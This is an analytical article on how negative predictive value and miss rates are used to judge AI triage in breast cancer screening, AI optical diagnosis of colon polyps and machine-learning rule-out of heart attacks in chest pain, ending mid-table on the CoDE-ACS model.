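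Interval cancers are slow to count because researchers have to wait for them to appear. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022. Follow-up took two years, and the cancer registry needed about six more months to record every case. The final results came out in January 2026. In the UK, where women are screened every three years, the wait is longer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 Scottish women screened in 2023, but data on their interval cancers were not yet available when it was published in March 2026. The researchers simulated a workflow in which one radiologist read every mammogram and the software replaced the second reader whenever neither the radiologist nor the software flagged the woman for recall. This would have cut readings by 37% and still detected every cancer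 that double reading found, but whether it would lead to more interval cancers is still unknown.

Interval cancers are also rare, so MASAI needed about 100,000 women. It was a non-inferiority trial, meaning the researchers decided beforehand how much worse the new approach could be and still be acceptable. The new approach passes if the confidence interval excludes anything worse than this margin. MASAI's margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, or about 0.35 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

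Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48).

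Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. NPV would have reflected little of the difference in sensitivity. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so a woman whom the radiologists did not recall had about a 99.84% chance of staying free of an interval cancer in the AI group and 99.82% in the control group.

The higher sensitivity also calls for some caution. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance accounts for the gap, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screen, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is mildly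 reassuring. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round.

Not every interval cancer is a reading error. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, an American review of 148 cases, classified 17% as reading errors and found faint signs that a radiologist could have acted on in another 26%. The AI software flagged about nine in ten cases in each of these two groups.

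This makes a non-inferiority result less reassuring. If the Swiss proportion held in Sweden, only about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the control group would have been visible at screening, and a different way of reading can change only those. A 20% rise in all interval cancers would then mean a rise of more than 60% in the ones a reader could have caught, and an overall rise just under 20% would still have met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

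### Mammograms with no human reader

No study described here has left a large group of women's mammograms unread by radiologists and then counted the women's interval cancers. The best evidence comes from two prospective studies in which radiologists read every mammogram, so the researchers could check which cancers the software would have missed.

In Córdoba, Spain, the AITIC trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women, as OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara's scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The AI strategy needed 64% fewer readings. It found 228 cancers, against 198 for double reading, but it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women recalled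 for 30 more cancers. That increase failed the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed a relative rise of 5%. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recall passed, but a relative rise of nearly 15% cannot meet a 5% margin.)

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues was far larger, covering 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's software, which tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using the software cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert, called a safety net.

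| | AITIC | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled low risk | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Known cancers | 252 | 2,881 |
| Known cancers labelled low risk | 11 | 45 |
| Missed share | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Cancers labelled low risk, per 1,000 women screened | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| No-skill NPV | 99.19% | 99.38% |
| NPV | 99.94% | 99.98% |

Both tools did far better than random labels. A mammogram labeled low risk had about 7% of the average cancer risk in AITIC and about 3% in PRAIM. The share of cancers missed was almost three times as high in AITIC as in PRAIM, but the NPVs differed by 0.04 of a percentage point.

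Both shares of missed cancers are minimums, because the only known cancers are those that screening found. According to OncoDaily, AITIC's paired design meant that interval cancers could not be assessed. Every woman's mammogram went through both strategies, so there was no separate group whose later cancers would show the effect of the AI strategy alone.

Another problem with PRAIM is that radiologists who used the software could see the "normal" tag, which may have made them less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on images with that tag, compared with 30 seconds on images without a tag. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms where at least one of them used the software (1.3 per 10,000), and 25 among the 107,164 where neither did (2.3 per 10,000). The numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists may have chosen the software for easier cases. But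 if the tag did make them less careful, some cancers they would otherwise have found were counted as correct low-risk labels. The missed share was 2.1% where neither radiologist saw the tag, which is probably the safer estimate.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged images. The AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation covers only cancers found at screening.

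Retrospective work suggests the same. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. The analysis estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Yao and Chae describe this as sending only high-risk scans for a second reading. If the 70% refers to all readings, though, some scans would have no human reader, because eliminating all second readings would cut the total by only half.

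### Comparing the software with human readers

Supporters of leaving low-risk mammograms unread argue that AI should be compared with current practice, not with zero misses, because human readers miss cancers too. They are right that readers miss cancers. Double reading missed 26% of cancers in the MASAI control group, counting interval cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 to 72% in the German programme from 2011 to 2016.

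In AITIC, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that double reading found: 11 that the AI labelled low risk and 13 that radiologists saw and did not recall. Reading without AI missed 54. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, compares only the 11 with the 54. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy, but by less.

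The comparison also combines two changes, giving radiologists the software's help and leaving low-risk mammograms unread. All 54 extra cancers came from mammograms that radiologists read with that help, and leaving the others unread added none. A programme could keep the help and still have someone read the low-risk mammograms, so that is the alternative to compare with the no-reader approach.

ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the 11 cancers labelled low risk, or 10 of them, had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader would on average have found half of those 10, plus the one that both saw, or about 6. On this rough estimate, all 11 cancers would be missed with no reader and about 5 with one reader.

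Finding those 6 would take 19,917 readings, about 3,300 for each cancer. Among the higher-scoring mammograms, radiologists found one cancer for every 100 readings. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers by reading every normal-tagged image twice. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, that is roughly 125 hours of work for each cancer. A programme short of radiologists might well find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere, for instance to clear a backlog of women waiting for screening. Whether that justifies the missed cancers depends on what miss rate is acceptable, which emergency doctors have had to decide for chest pain.

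AI can also change which women have their cancers found early, even when the total number found stays the same. In a Dutch study, Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found that AI missed some cancers that human readers recalled and detected a similar number that the readers missed.

The cancers may also differ in seriousness. In PRAIM, AI support raised detection of cancers confined to the milk ducts by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers detected could have been due to chance. A tool that finds more cancers confined to the ducts but misses a few invasive ones could increase the total number found while leaving women worse off. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose study Diagnostic Imaging (2025) also covered, found that the cancers AI missed were commonly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests the misses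 are relatively mild. They concluded that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results, but they were considering a programme that screens women every year. Swedish women wait up to two years between screenings and British women three, which gives a missed cancer more time to grow.

The evidence therefore supports the one-reader approach fairly well, because MASAI compared it directly with current practice in randomised groups, with interval cancers as the outcome. The comparison for the no-reader approach is still extrapolated from cancers that human readers happened to find.

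### What regulators and screening programmes allow

In September 2026, Vara announced the first European certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certification covers only organised screening, and that at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram the software does not clear. Vara can now sell the product for this use, but each programme follows its national guidelines. Vara acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit this use, and it expects no programme to switch immediately. The Next Web also notes that PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, tested AI-supported double reading, not clearing mammograms without a radiologist.

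Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, thresholds, cancer detection and recalls. The system returns a site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. This should catch sudden faults, such as a new X-ray machine that disrupts the scores, but a gradual rise in missed cancers would be harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year finds about 124 cancers at PRAIM's overall rate. If the share of cancers the software missed rose from 2% to 10%, the site would find about 114, and chance alone often moves the yearly count by that much. Radiologists would no longer be reading the images that could show whether the software was missing more cancers. AI in colonoscopy also faces this loss of the reference standard.

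Other products have narrower permission. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers using Transpara to rule out cancer without a reader, although AITIC tested that use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices and mammography in the United States, lists "interpretation by qualified physicians" in its guidance as part of high-quality mammography. According to the FDA record reproduced by Innolitics, the American triage tool MammoSightAI is intended to put the most suspicious mammograms first in the queue, and a radiologist remains responsible for reviewing every one.

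De Vries and colleagues report that AI is already in routine use in the Danish capital region, where reading workload has fallen by a third, and in clinics in Hungary and the United States. The UK is running a trial first. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports plans to recruit nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test five AI systems. The ISRCTN registry lists three arms: AI in place of the second reader, AI for triage, and current double reading. The researchers also plan to compare accuracy by age, ethnicity and breast density, and to develop a way to monitor the software after a national rollout.

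## Colon polyps: a professional standard written in NPV

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the colon and often finds polyps, small growths on the lining. Some are adenomas, which can become cancer over many years. Others, including most hyperplastic polyps, are harmless. Most polyps are diminutive, meaning 5 mm or smaller, and about 1 in 3,000 of these contains cancer, according to the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) in *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*.

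Endoscopists still remove nearly all diminutive polyps and send them to a pathologist, partly because the result helps set the date of the patient's next colonoscopy. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one case of bowel cancer.

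Doctors could instead judge each polyp by its appearance on the screen, which is called optical diagnosis, and leave the harmless-looking ones in place. The proposal covers only the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last stretch of the bowel, because polyps higher up are more often adenomas. Sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer, are also more dangerous higher up. AI software can now make the optical diagnosis during the procedure.

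### The American threshold of 90%

In 2011 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) set a standard for the "diagnose and leave" strategy. An imaging technology must have an NPV for adenoma of at least 90% when endoscopists use it with high confidence on diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon. The standard applies per polyp, not per patient. For "resect and discard", in which the endoscopist removes the polyp but skips the pathology, the timing of the next colonoscopy must match the pathology-based timing at least 90% of the time.

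A residual risk of 10% is more than a hundred times the risk in the breast screening studies, but the missed lesion is an adenoma rather than a cancer. The ESGE statement describes a Japanese study in which none of 508 untreated diminutive adenomas became advanced within five years. In a smaller review, 2 of 340 became advanced within two or three years. These periods are short for a disease that develops slowly, so the longer-term estimates come from models. One simulated a screening programme that used both strategies and found about 5 extra bowel cancers per 100,000 people and a saving of €6 per person, or roughly €130,000 for each extra cancer.

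The ASGE checked its threshold against the evidence in *ASGE Technology Committee systematic review and meta-analysis assessing the ASGE PIVI thresholds* (2015), which pooled 19 studies of narrow-band imaging. This technique uses filtered light to bring out a polyp's surface pattern and blood vessels. The NPV was 91% overall (95% confidence interval 88% to 94%), 93% for experts and 87% for novices. The society then endorsed diagnose and leave for trained endoscopists who make the assessment with high confidence.

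The share of polyps that were adenomas ranged from 18% to 88% across those studies. An endoscopist with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have an NPV of 97% at the lowest share and 52% at the highest. The pooled 91% therefore reflects the mix of polyps as well as the endoscopists' skill, and the gap between experts and novices may too.

### How the adenoma rate decides who passes

MDedge reports that 35% to 50% of diminutive polyps are neoplastic (adenomas or other growths that could become cancer), with the highest risk at the far end of the colon. The table applies the NPV formula to an endoscopist with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both parts of the colon, using illustrative neoplasia rates of 30% for the lower colon and 60% for the upper colon.

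| Adenoma rate | No-skill NPV | Endoscopist's NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 30% (lower colon) | 70% | 94.9% |
| 47% | 53% | 90.0% |
| 60% (upper colon) | 40% | 84.2% |

This endoscopist passes only when fewer than about 47% of the polyps are adenomas. If 10% or fewer are adenomas, random labels would pass too.

### Three AI studies with very different NPVs

Medtronic's GI Genius software marks polyps on the colonoscopy screen and classifies them as adenoma or not. *Artificial Intelligence Allows Leaving-In-Situ Colorectal Polyps* (Hassan, Balsamo and colleagues, 2022) tested it in Italy on 295 diminutive polyps from the rectum and sigmoid colon. The software classified 98.6% of them, and its NPV was 97.6%, well above the American threshold.

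Lagström and colleagues tested the third generation of GI Genius at four Danish centres. About 40% of the patients had come for colonoscopy after a positive stool test for hidden blood, and such patients are more likely to have adenomas. Of 221 diminutive polyps from the rectum and sigmoid colon, the software classified 184 and returned "no prediction" for 33. Of the 31 polyps it labelled low risk, 8 were adenomas, so the NPV was 74% (95% confidence interval 55% to 88%).

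The paper also quotes an earlier study of CAD EYE, a rival system from Fujifilm. The table compares the results of the three studies for the software alone. The adenoma rates for the two earlier studies are calculated from the other figures.

| | GI Genius, Italy | CAD EYE | GI Genius, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma rate | 11% | 43% | 62.5% |
| No-skill NPV | 89% | 57% | 37.5% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 82% | 93% |
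| Specificity | 93% | 89% | 33% |
| NPV | 97.6% | 86.7% | 74% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The negative likelihood ratios are almost identical, so a low-risk label reduced the odds of adenoma by about 80% in every study. Nearly all the difference in NPV comes from the adenoma rate. The Danish sensitivity and specificity would give an NPV of 97.4% at the Italian adenoma rate, and the Italian figures would give 76% at the Danish rate.

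The software nevertheless performed much worse in Denmark, although the difference is not visible in its NPV. It recognised only a third of the harmless polyps. Endoscopists who followed it would have left in place 14% of all diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, compared with 82% in Italy, so most of the benefit would have disappeared. Lagström and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have mistaken some adenomas for normal tissue, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. They also suggest that journals may favour positive results.

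The NPV also depends on which polyps count as harmless. The American threshold applies to adenomas, and the Danish researchers counted sessile serrated lesions without abnormal cells as non-adenomas. Across the whole colon, the software labelled 78 polyps low risk, including 14 adenomas and 34 of these lesions. Counting the lesions as misses would cut the NPV from 82% to 38%. The effect should be smaller in the rectum and sigmoid colon, where such lesions are less common, but it is a good reason not to extend the strategy to the upper colon.

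### Whether AI improves on an unaided endoscopist

In practice an endoscopist would see the software's reading and then decide. *The Augmented Colonoscopy with Computer-Aided polyp Characterization (AC-CADx) study* (2025) compared trainees who used GI Genius with experts who watched recordings without it. On 223 diminutive polyps from the rectum and sigmoid colon, the NPV was 90.2% for the trainees, 90.3% for the experts and 93.2% for the software alone. The trainees met the American standard of 90%, as the study concludes, but one more adenoma among the polyps they labelled low risk would have put them below it. The confidence interval for their NPV runs from 85% to 94%.

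A larger study in Montreal found little benefit from the software. In *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues (2026) followed 30 endoscopists, 17 of them trainees, who assessed 1,827 diminutive polyps throughout the colon.

| | Endoscopist with AI | Endoscopist without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for adenoma | 85.6% | 83.8% | 76.1% |
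| Share of readings made with high confidence | 84.9% | 81.1% | not reported |

The difference in sensitivity between assisted and unassisted endoscopists could easily be due to chance, and their specificities were similar. The study was not randomised. Endoscopists used the software when it was available in the room and they chose to, so the two sets of polyps may have differed. Because 61% of the polyps were adenomas, the assisted endoscopists would have had an NPV of only about 81% even with perfect specificity.

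*Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, a meta-analysis, had similar findings. According to Medznat's summary, four studies with 2,503 polyps recorded endoscopists' opinions before and after they saw the software's reading. The share of neoplastic polyps that endoscopists would have wrongly left in place fell from 8.2% to 7.5%, and the share of harmless polyps spared removal rose from 55.4% to 58.4%, but neither change was significant.

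The software also did no better than experts in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that CAD EYE had 86% sensitivity and 91% specificity in the 2026 CADLY2 trial, compared with 90% and about 92% for expert endoscopists. Robert Hüneburg, who led the study, said current systems are not reliable enough to replace pathology for these patients.

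### A randomised trial of leaving polyps in place

Accuracy studies cannot show what happens when endoscopists act on the label. *Artificial Intelligence for Leaving in Situ Colorectal Polyps* (Antonelli, Desideri and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at four Italian centres that tested this. Experienced endoscopists used AI in both groups. In one group, they left in place diminutive rectal and sigmoid polyps that looked hyperplastic, and in the other they removed every polyp they found. The results below cover the 847 patients with adequate bowel preparation.

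| | Leave in place | Remove all |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 417 | 430 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Polyps removed per patient | 1.48 | 2.98 |
| Share of removed polyps that were adenomas or cancer | 68.7% | 32.2% |

Total removals fell by about 50%. Antonelli and colleagues describe this as the reduction in unnecessary removals, but removals of polyps that were neither adenoma nor cancer fell by 77%, from 2.02 to 0.46 per patient.

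The trial's main measure was the share of patients with at least one adenoma found, with a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. The result met that margin, with a confidence interval from 8.1 points lower to 5.3 points higher. But the margin is wide when fewer than half the patients have an adenoma. The measure also does not capture many misses, because a patient still counts toward the share if the endoscopist removes one adenoma and leaves another in place.

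The number of adenomas per patient is more informative. Its confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 14% in the leave-in-place group, or about 0.13 adenomas per patient. Endoscopists in that group left roughly 1.5 more polyps per patient. If the groups had similar polyps to begin with, at most about 9% of the polyps left were adenomas, for an NPV of at least 91%. The estimate is rough, but it comes from endoscopists who actually left polyps in place.

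### Why Europe chose sensitivity and specificity

The ESGE took a different approach from the American society and asked 22 experts to vote on standards for endoscopists and AI systems, again for high-confidence readings. For leaving polyps in place in the rectum and sigmoid colon, 21 of the 22 supported requiring at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. For resect and discard, they unanimously accepted 80% for both. An error there has milder consequences because the polyp has already been removed and only the date of the next colonoscopy may be wrong.

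The society said it wanted standards that are easier to measure, and called the American criteria "impractical and difficult to implement in daily practice." It didn't cite NPV's dependence on prevalence as the reason, although the simulation behind the new standards illustrates that problem well.

That simulation applied a virtual endoscopist to two real groups of patients. When the endoscopist correctly identified 90% of adenomas and 80% of hyperplastic polyps, he or she left 26 neoplastic and 324 harmless polyps in place per 1,000 people who were screened by colonoscopy and had at least one diminutive polyp. The NPV was therefore about 93%, which meets the American standard. With the same accuracy, the endoscopist left 37 neoplastic and 182 harmless polyps in place per 1,000 such people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. That is an NPV of about 83%, which is below the standard.

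Supporters of an NPV standard could argue that failing is the right result for the second group, because one in six of the polyps left in those patients would be neoplastic. Diminutive polyps are also more worrying in this setting. The ESGE statement cites pooled data in which 7.1% had advanced features in patients with a positive stool test, compared with 1.5% in other colonoscopy groups. An NPV standard becomes stricter as adenomas become more common. If 60% of polyps are adenomas and specificity is 80%, reaching an NPV of 90% requires a sensitivity of about 94%.

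The same property makes the standard very lenient where adenomas are rare. At the Italian study's rate of 11%, an endoscopist with 80% specificity could miss two in three adenomas and still pass. A minimum sensitivity prevents that. GI Genius missed 18% of adenomas in the Italian study, so it easily met the American standard but fell short of the European one. A minimum specificity ensures that the strategy spares enough harmless polyps to be worthwhile. The software in Denmark would not have spared enough.

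The software's sensitivity and specificity are not fixed either, as the drop in specificity from 93% to 33% shows. A hospital would do best to require both standards on its own patients. This is achievable. Lagström and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists using another system, EndoBRAIN, had 90.4% sensitivity, 85.9% specificity and an NPV of 92.8%.

### A polyp left in place gets no pathology

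The accuracy studies could calculate NPV because endoscopists removed the polyps labelled low risk and pathologists examined them. Once a hospital adopts diagnose and leave, pathologists examine only the polyps that are removed, so the hospital knows how many of those were adenomas but not how many adenomas it left behind. It can no longer measure NPV, sensitivity or specificity from routine data. If it calculated sensitivity from only the polyps with a pathology result, it would omit the missed adenomas and get a figure close to 100%, an error called verification bias.

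Suppose a hospital finds 1,000 diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, and 300 of them are adenomas. Its endoscopists start with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The table compares a fall in their sensitivity with a harmless change in the patients.

| | At the start | Sensitivity falls to 70% | Adenoma rate falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps removed | 410 | 350 | 375 |
| Share of removed polyps that are adenomas | 66% | 60% | 60% |
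| Adenomas left in place | 30 | 90 | 25 |
| NPV | 94.9% | 86.2% | 96.0% |

The hospital can see only the first two rows. In both later scenarios, it removes somewhat fewer polyps, and 60% of those removed are adenomas. But the endoscopists leave three times as many adenomas in place as before in one scenario, and fewer than before in the other.

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about some misses from interval cancers. That signal would be much weaker for colon polyps, because most small adenomas grow slowly or never become cancer, and a later colonoscopy may find new polyps as well as old ones. This problem already exists in practice. The ESGE statement cites an international survey of 808 endoscopists in which 52% said they left diminutive polyps that looked harmless.

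One remedy is to keep removing a random sample of the polyps labelled low risk. If the hospital in the example removed one in ten of its 590, pathologists would examine 59 and find about 3 adenomas. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 30 missed adenomas, which the hospital can use to recalculate NPV and sensitivity. The sample has to be random because endoscopists would probably choose the polyps they were least sure about, making the NPV look worse than it is. The sampled patients would gain little from the removal, but they would be getting the same care nearly everyone gets today.

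The sample also has to be large enough. With 3 adenomas among 59 polyps, the 95% confidence interval for the residual risk runs from about 1% to 14%, so the hospital could not tell whether it still met the American standard. It would need about 150 polyps with the same proportion of adenomas to bring the upper limit down to 10%. A large department could sample that many, but checking each endoscopist separately would take years.

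The ESGE statement suggests assuming that pathologists misclassify about 10% of polyps unless several specialists review them. An endoscopist who was always right could then appear to have an NPV of only about 90% when judged against pathology, so a hospital should have specialists review the sampled polyps that seem to be misses.

Reviewing recordings would avoid the extra removals. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors for evaluation of computer-aided optical polyp* describes a prospective study in Montreal of auditors who evaluate AI-assisted diagnoses. An auditor can catch careless readings but has only the image to judge from. The experts who reviewed recordings in the AC-CADx study had an NPV of 90.3%, so about one in ten of the polyps they labelled low risk was an adenoma.

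*Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) proposes skipping pathology only when the endoscopist and the software agree. A pathologist would still examine the polyps they disagree on, which could show whether the endoscopist or the software is right more often. Adenomas that both mistake for harmless polyps would be missed, and estimating their number would require pathology on a random sample of the polyps that both call harmless.

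## Chest pain: how low a miss rate is low enough to send someone home

A missed heart attack can kill within days, so emergency doctors sending home a patient with chest pain accept much less than the 10% residual risk allowed under the American standard for colon polyps. The target in the main chest pain studies is an NPV of at least 99.5%.

Chest pain leads to about 6.5 million US emergency department visits a year (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021, *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*). Some heart attacks show up at once on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For everyone else, doctors rely on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. With one common test, the upper limit of normal is 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men.

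Troponin takes hours to rise, so a normal result soon after the pain starts does not exclude a heart attack. Doctors used to keep many patients for a second test 6 to 12 hours after the pain began. Newer tests can measure levels far below the normal limit, and a patient with a very low level on arrival may be able to go home after a single test. Reducing care here means skipping the second test and the hospital admission that often goes with it.

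### What doctors say they would accept

Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed clinicians about the risk they would tolerate. Weinstock and colleagues repeated the question at an emergency medicine conference in 2018, asking 509 clinicians what risk of a major cardiac event (death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart) they would accept after a reassuring assessment. Of these, 47% would accept no more than 0.1%. Only 29% would accept 1% to 2%, the range that the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed later that year. General practitioners in the Netherlands want a miss rate between 0.1% and 1%, according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*.

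One reason for such caution is that missed heart attacks lead to more malpractice claims in the United States than any other condition. A patient who catches pneumonia during an unnecessary admission is less likely to blame the doctor who ordered it. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm contributes to the death of 1 in 164 hospital patients. Most of those patients are sicker than someone with chest pain and normal tests, so the figure overstates the danger of admitting that person. But the benefit of admission can also be small. In an earlier study of 7,266 patients admitted with chest pain, two negative troponin tests and no worrying signs, four had a serious cardiac event in hospital.

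"Miss rate" can also mean two different things, the share of heart attacks that are missed or the share of all patients who have a missed heart attack. Doctors have long quoted 2% for missed heart attacks, from a study in which 19 of 10,689 patients had a heart attack that emergency staff missed. Weinstock and colleagues object that 19 of 10,689 is less than 0.2%. Both figures could be right. If about 950 of those patients had heart attacks, the 19 would be 2% of the heart attacks but less than 0.2% of all the patients. A doctor who demands a miss rate below 1% could therefore be asking for either of two very different things, an NPV above 99% or a sensitivity above 99%.

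### When further testing stops helping

Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, proposed a way to calculate the acceptable risk instead of surveying doctors about what they feel comfortable with. Further testing helps patients whose disease it finds, but it exposes everyone tested to the harms of the test and patients with false alarms to unnecessary treatment. Below a certain probability of disease, called the test threshold, these harms outweigh the benefit.

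Suppose a further test finds 90% of heart attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of patients without one. Finding a heart attack lowers that patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. The treatment that follows a false alarm kills 1 patient in 200, and the test and the hospital stay it requires kill 1 in 5,000. These invented numbers show how the calculation works for 10,000 patients.

| Probability of a heart attack | Heart attacks found | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused |
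|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 90 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 1.5% | 135 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 3% | 270 | 13.5 | 6.9 |

The deaths caused hardly change, because nearly all the patients are free of the disease in every row. The deaths prevented rise in proportion to the number of heart attacks. The two are equal at a probability of about 1.5%, which the formula gives directly:

test threshold = (harm of test + false alarm rate × harm of false alarm) / (sensitivity × benefit of finding the disease + false alarm rate × harm of false alarm)

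With the numbers above, this is 0.0007 / 0.0455, or 1.5%. A patient whose risk is 1% is better off going home, even though 1 in 100 such patients is having a heart attack.

The threshold depends heavily on the next test. If that were only a second troponin test an hour later, with a false alarm rate of 2% and a risk of death of 1 in 50,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. A residual risk of 1% could therefore be low enough to justify skipping a treadmill test and a night in hospital, but not a second troponin test.

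Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, applied the method to acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and other sudden reductions in the heart's blood supply. Their test threshold was 2.0%. They estimated the risk for each of 7,059 emergency patients from the outcomes of earlier patients with the same eight characteristics, such as age, sex and ECG findings. The estimated risk was below 2.0% for 1,670 patients, and 28 of them (1.7%) had an event that counted as acute coronary syndrome within 30 days.

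That result is just under the threshold, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 2.4%, so the true risk could be above it. The 28 events also varied widely in seriousness. Three patients died and one had a heart attack. The other 24 counted because they had a procedure to restore blood flow, which may have been timely treatment rather than the result of a harmful delay.

The 99.5% target has a different origin. Anand, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin on Presentation to Rule Out Myocardial Infarction*, chose a troponin threshold of 5 ng/L because it was the highest level at which the NPV for a heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days exceeded 99.5%. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, adopted the same target for a machine-learning model called CoDE-ACS.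 They based the target on earlier analysis and an international survey of doctors.

| Standard | Acceptable residual risk | Equivalent NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Test threshold of Kline and colleagues | 2% | 98% |
| American College of Emergency Physicians, 2018 | 1% to 2% | 98% to 99% |
| 5 ng/L troponin threshold and CoDE-ACS | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Strictest 47% of clinicians surveyed in 2018 | 0.1% or less | 99.9% or more |

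The events differ from row to row, and the first two rows include procedures as well as heart attacks and deaths. Even so, the strictest doctors want a risk at least 20 times lower than the level at which Kline and colleagues calculated that testing stops helping. The 99.5% target is a compromise between these positions and does not come from a calculation of harms and benefits.

### How CoDE-ACS labels patients low risk

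Age, sex and kidney function all affect troponin levels, but doctors who use a fixed threshold apply the same cutoff to a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with kidney disease. CoDE-ACS combines the troponin level with 12 other variables, including age, sex, kidney function, time since symptoms began, ECG findings and blood pressure. It uses gradient-boosted trees to produce a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to equal the percentage probability of a heart attack.

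Doudesis and colleagues trained the model on 10,038 patients from ten Scottish hospitals. They built separate models for patients with a normal first troponin and those with a raised one. To set the low-risk threshold, they looked only at patients with a normal first result and required an NPV of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 90%. A score below 3 met both requirements, with an NPV of 99.5% (95% confidence interval 99.3% to 99.8%) and a sensitivity of 90.2% (84.7% to 95.0%).

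They then tested the model on 10,286 patients from seven earlier studies in six countries, of whom 1,299 (13%) had a heart attack. The AUROC was 0.953. The table compares a score below 3 with a troponin below 5 ng/L, both using only the first blood test.

| | CoDE-ACS | Fixed troponin threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled low risk | 61% | 27% |
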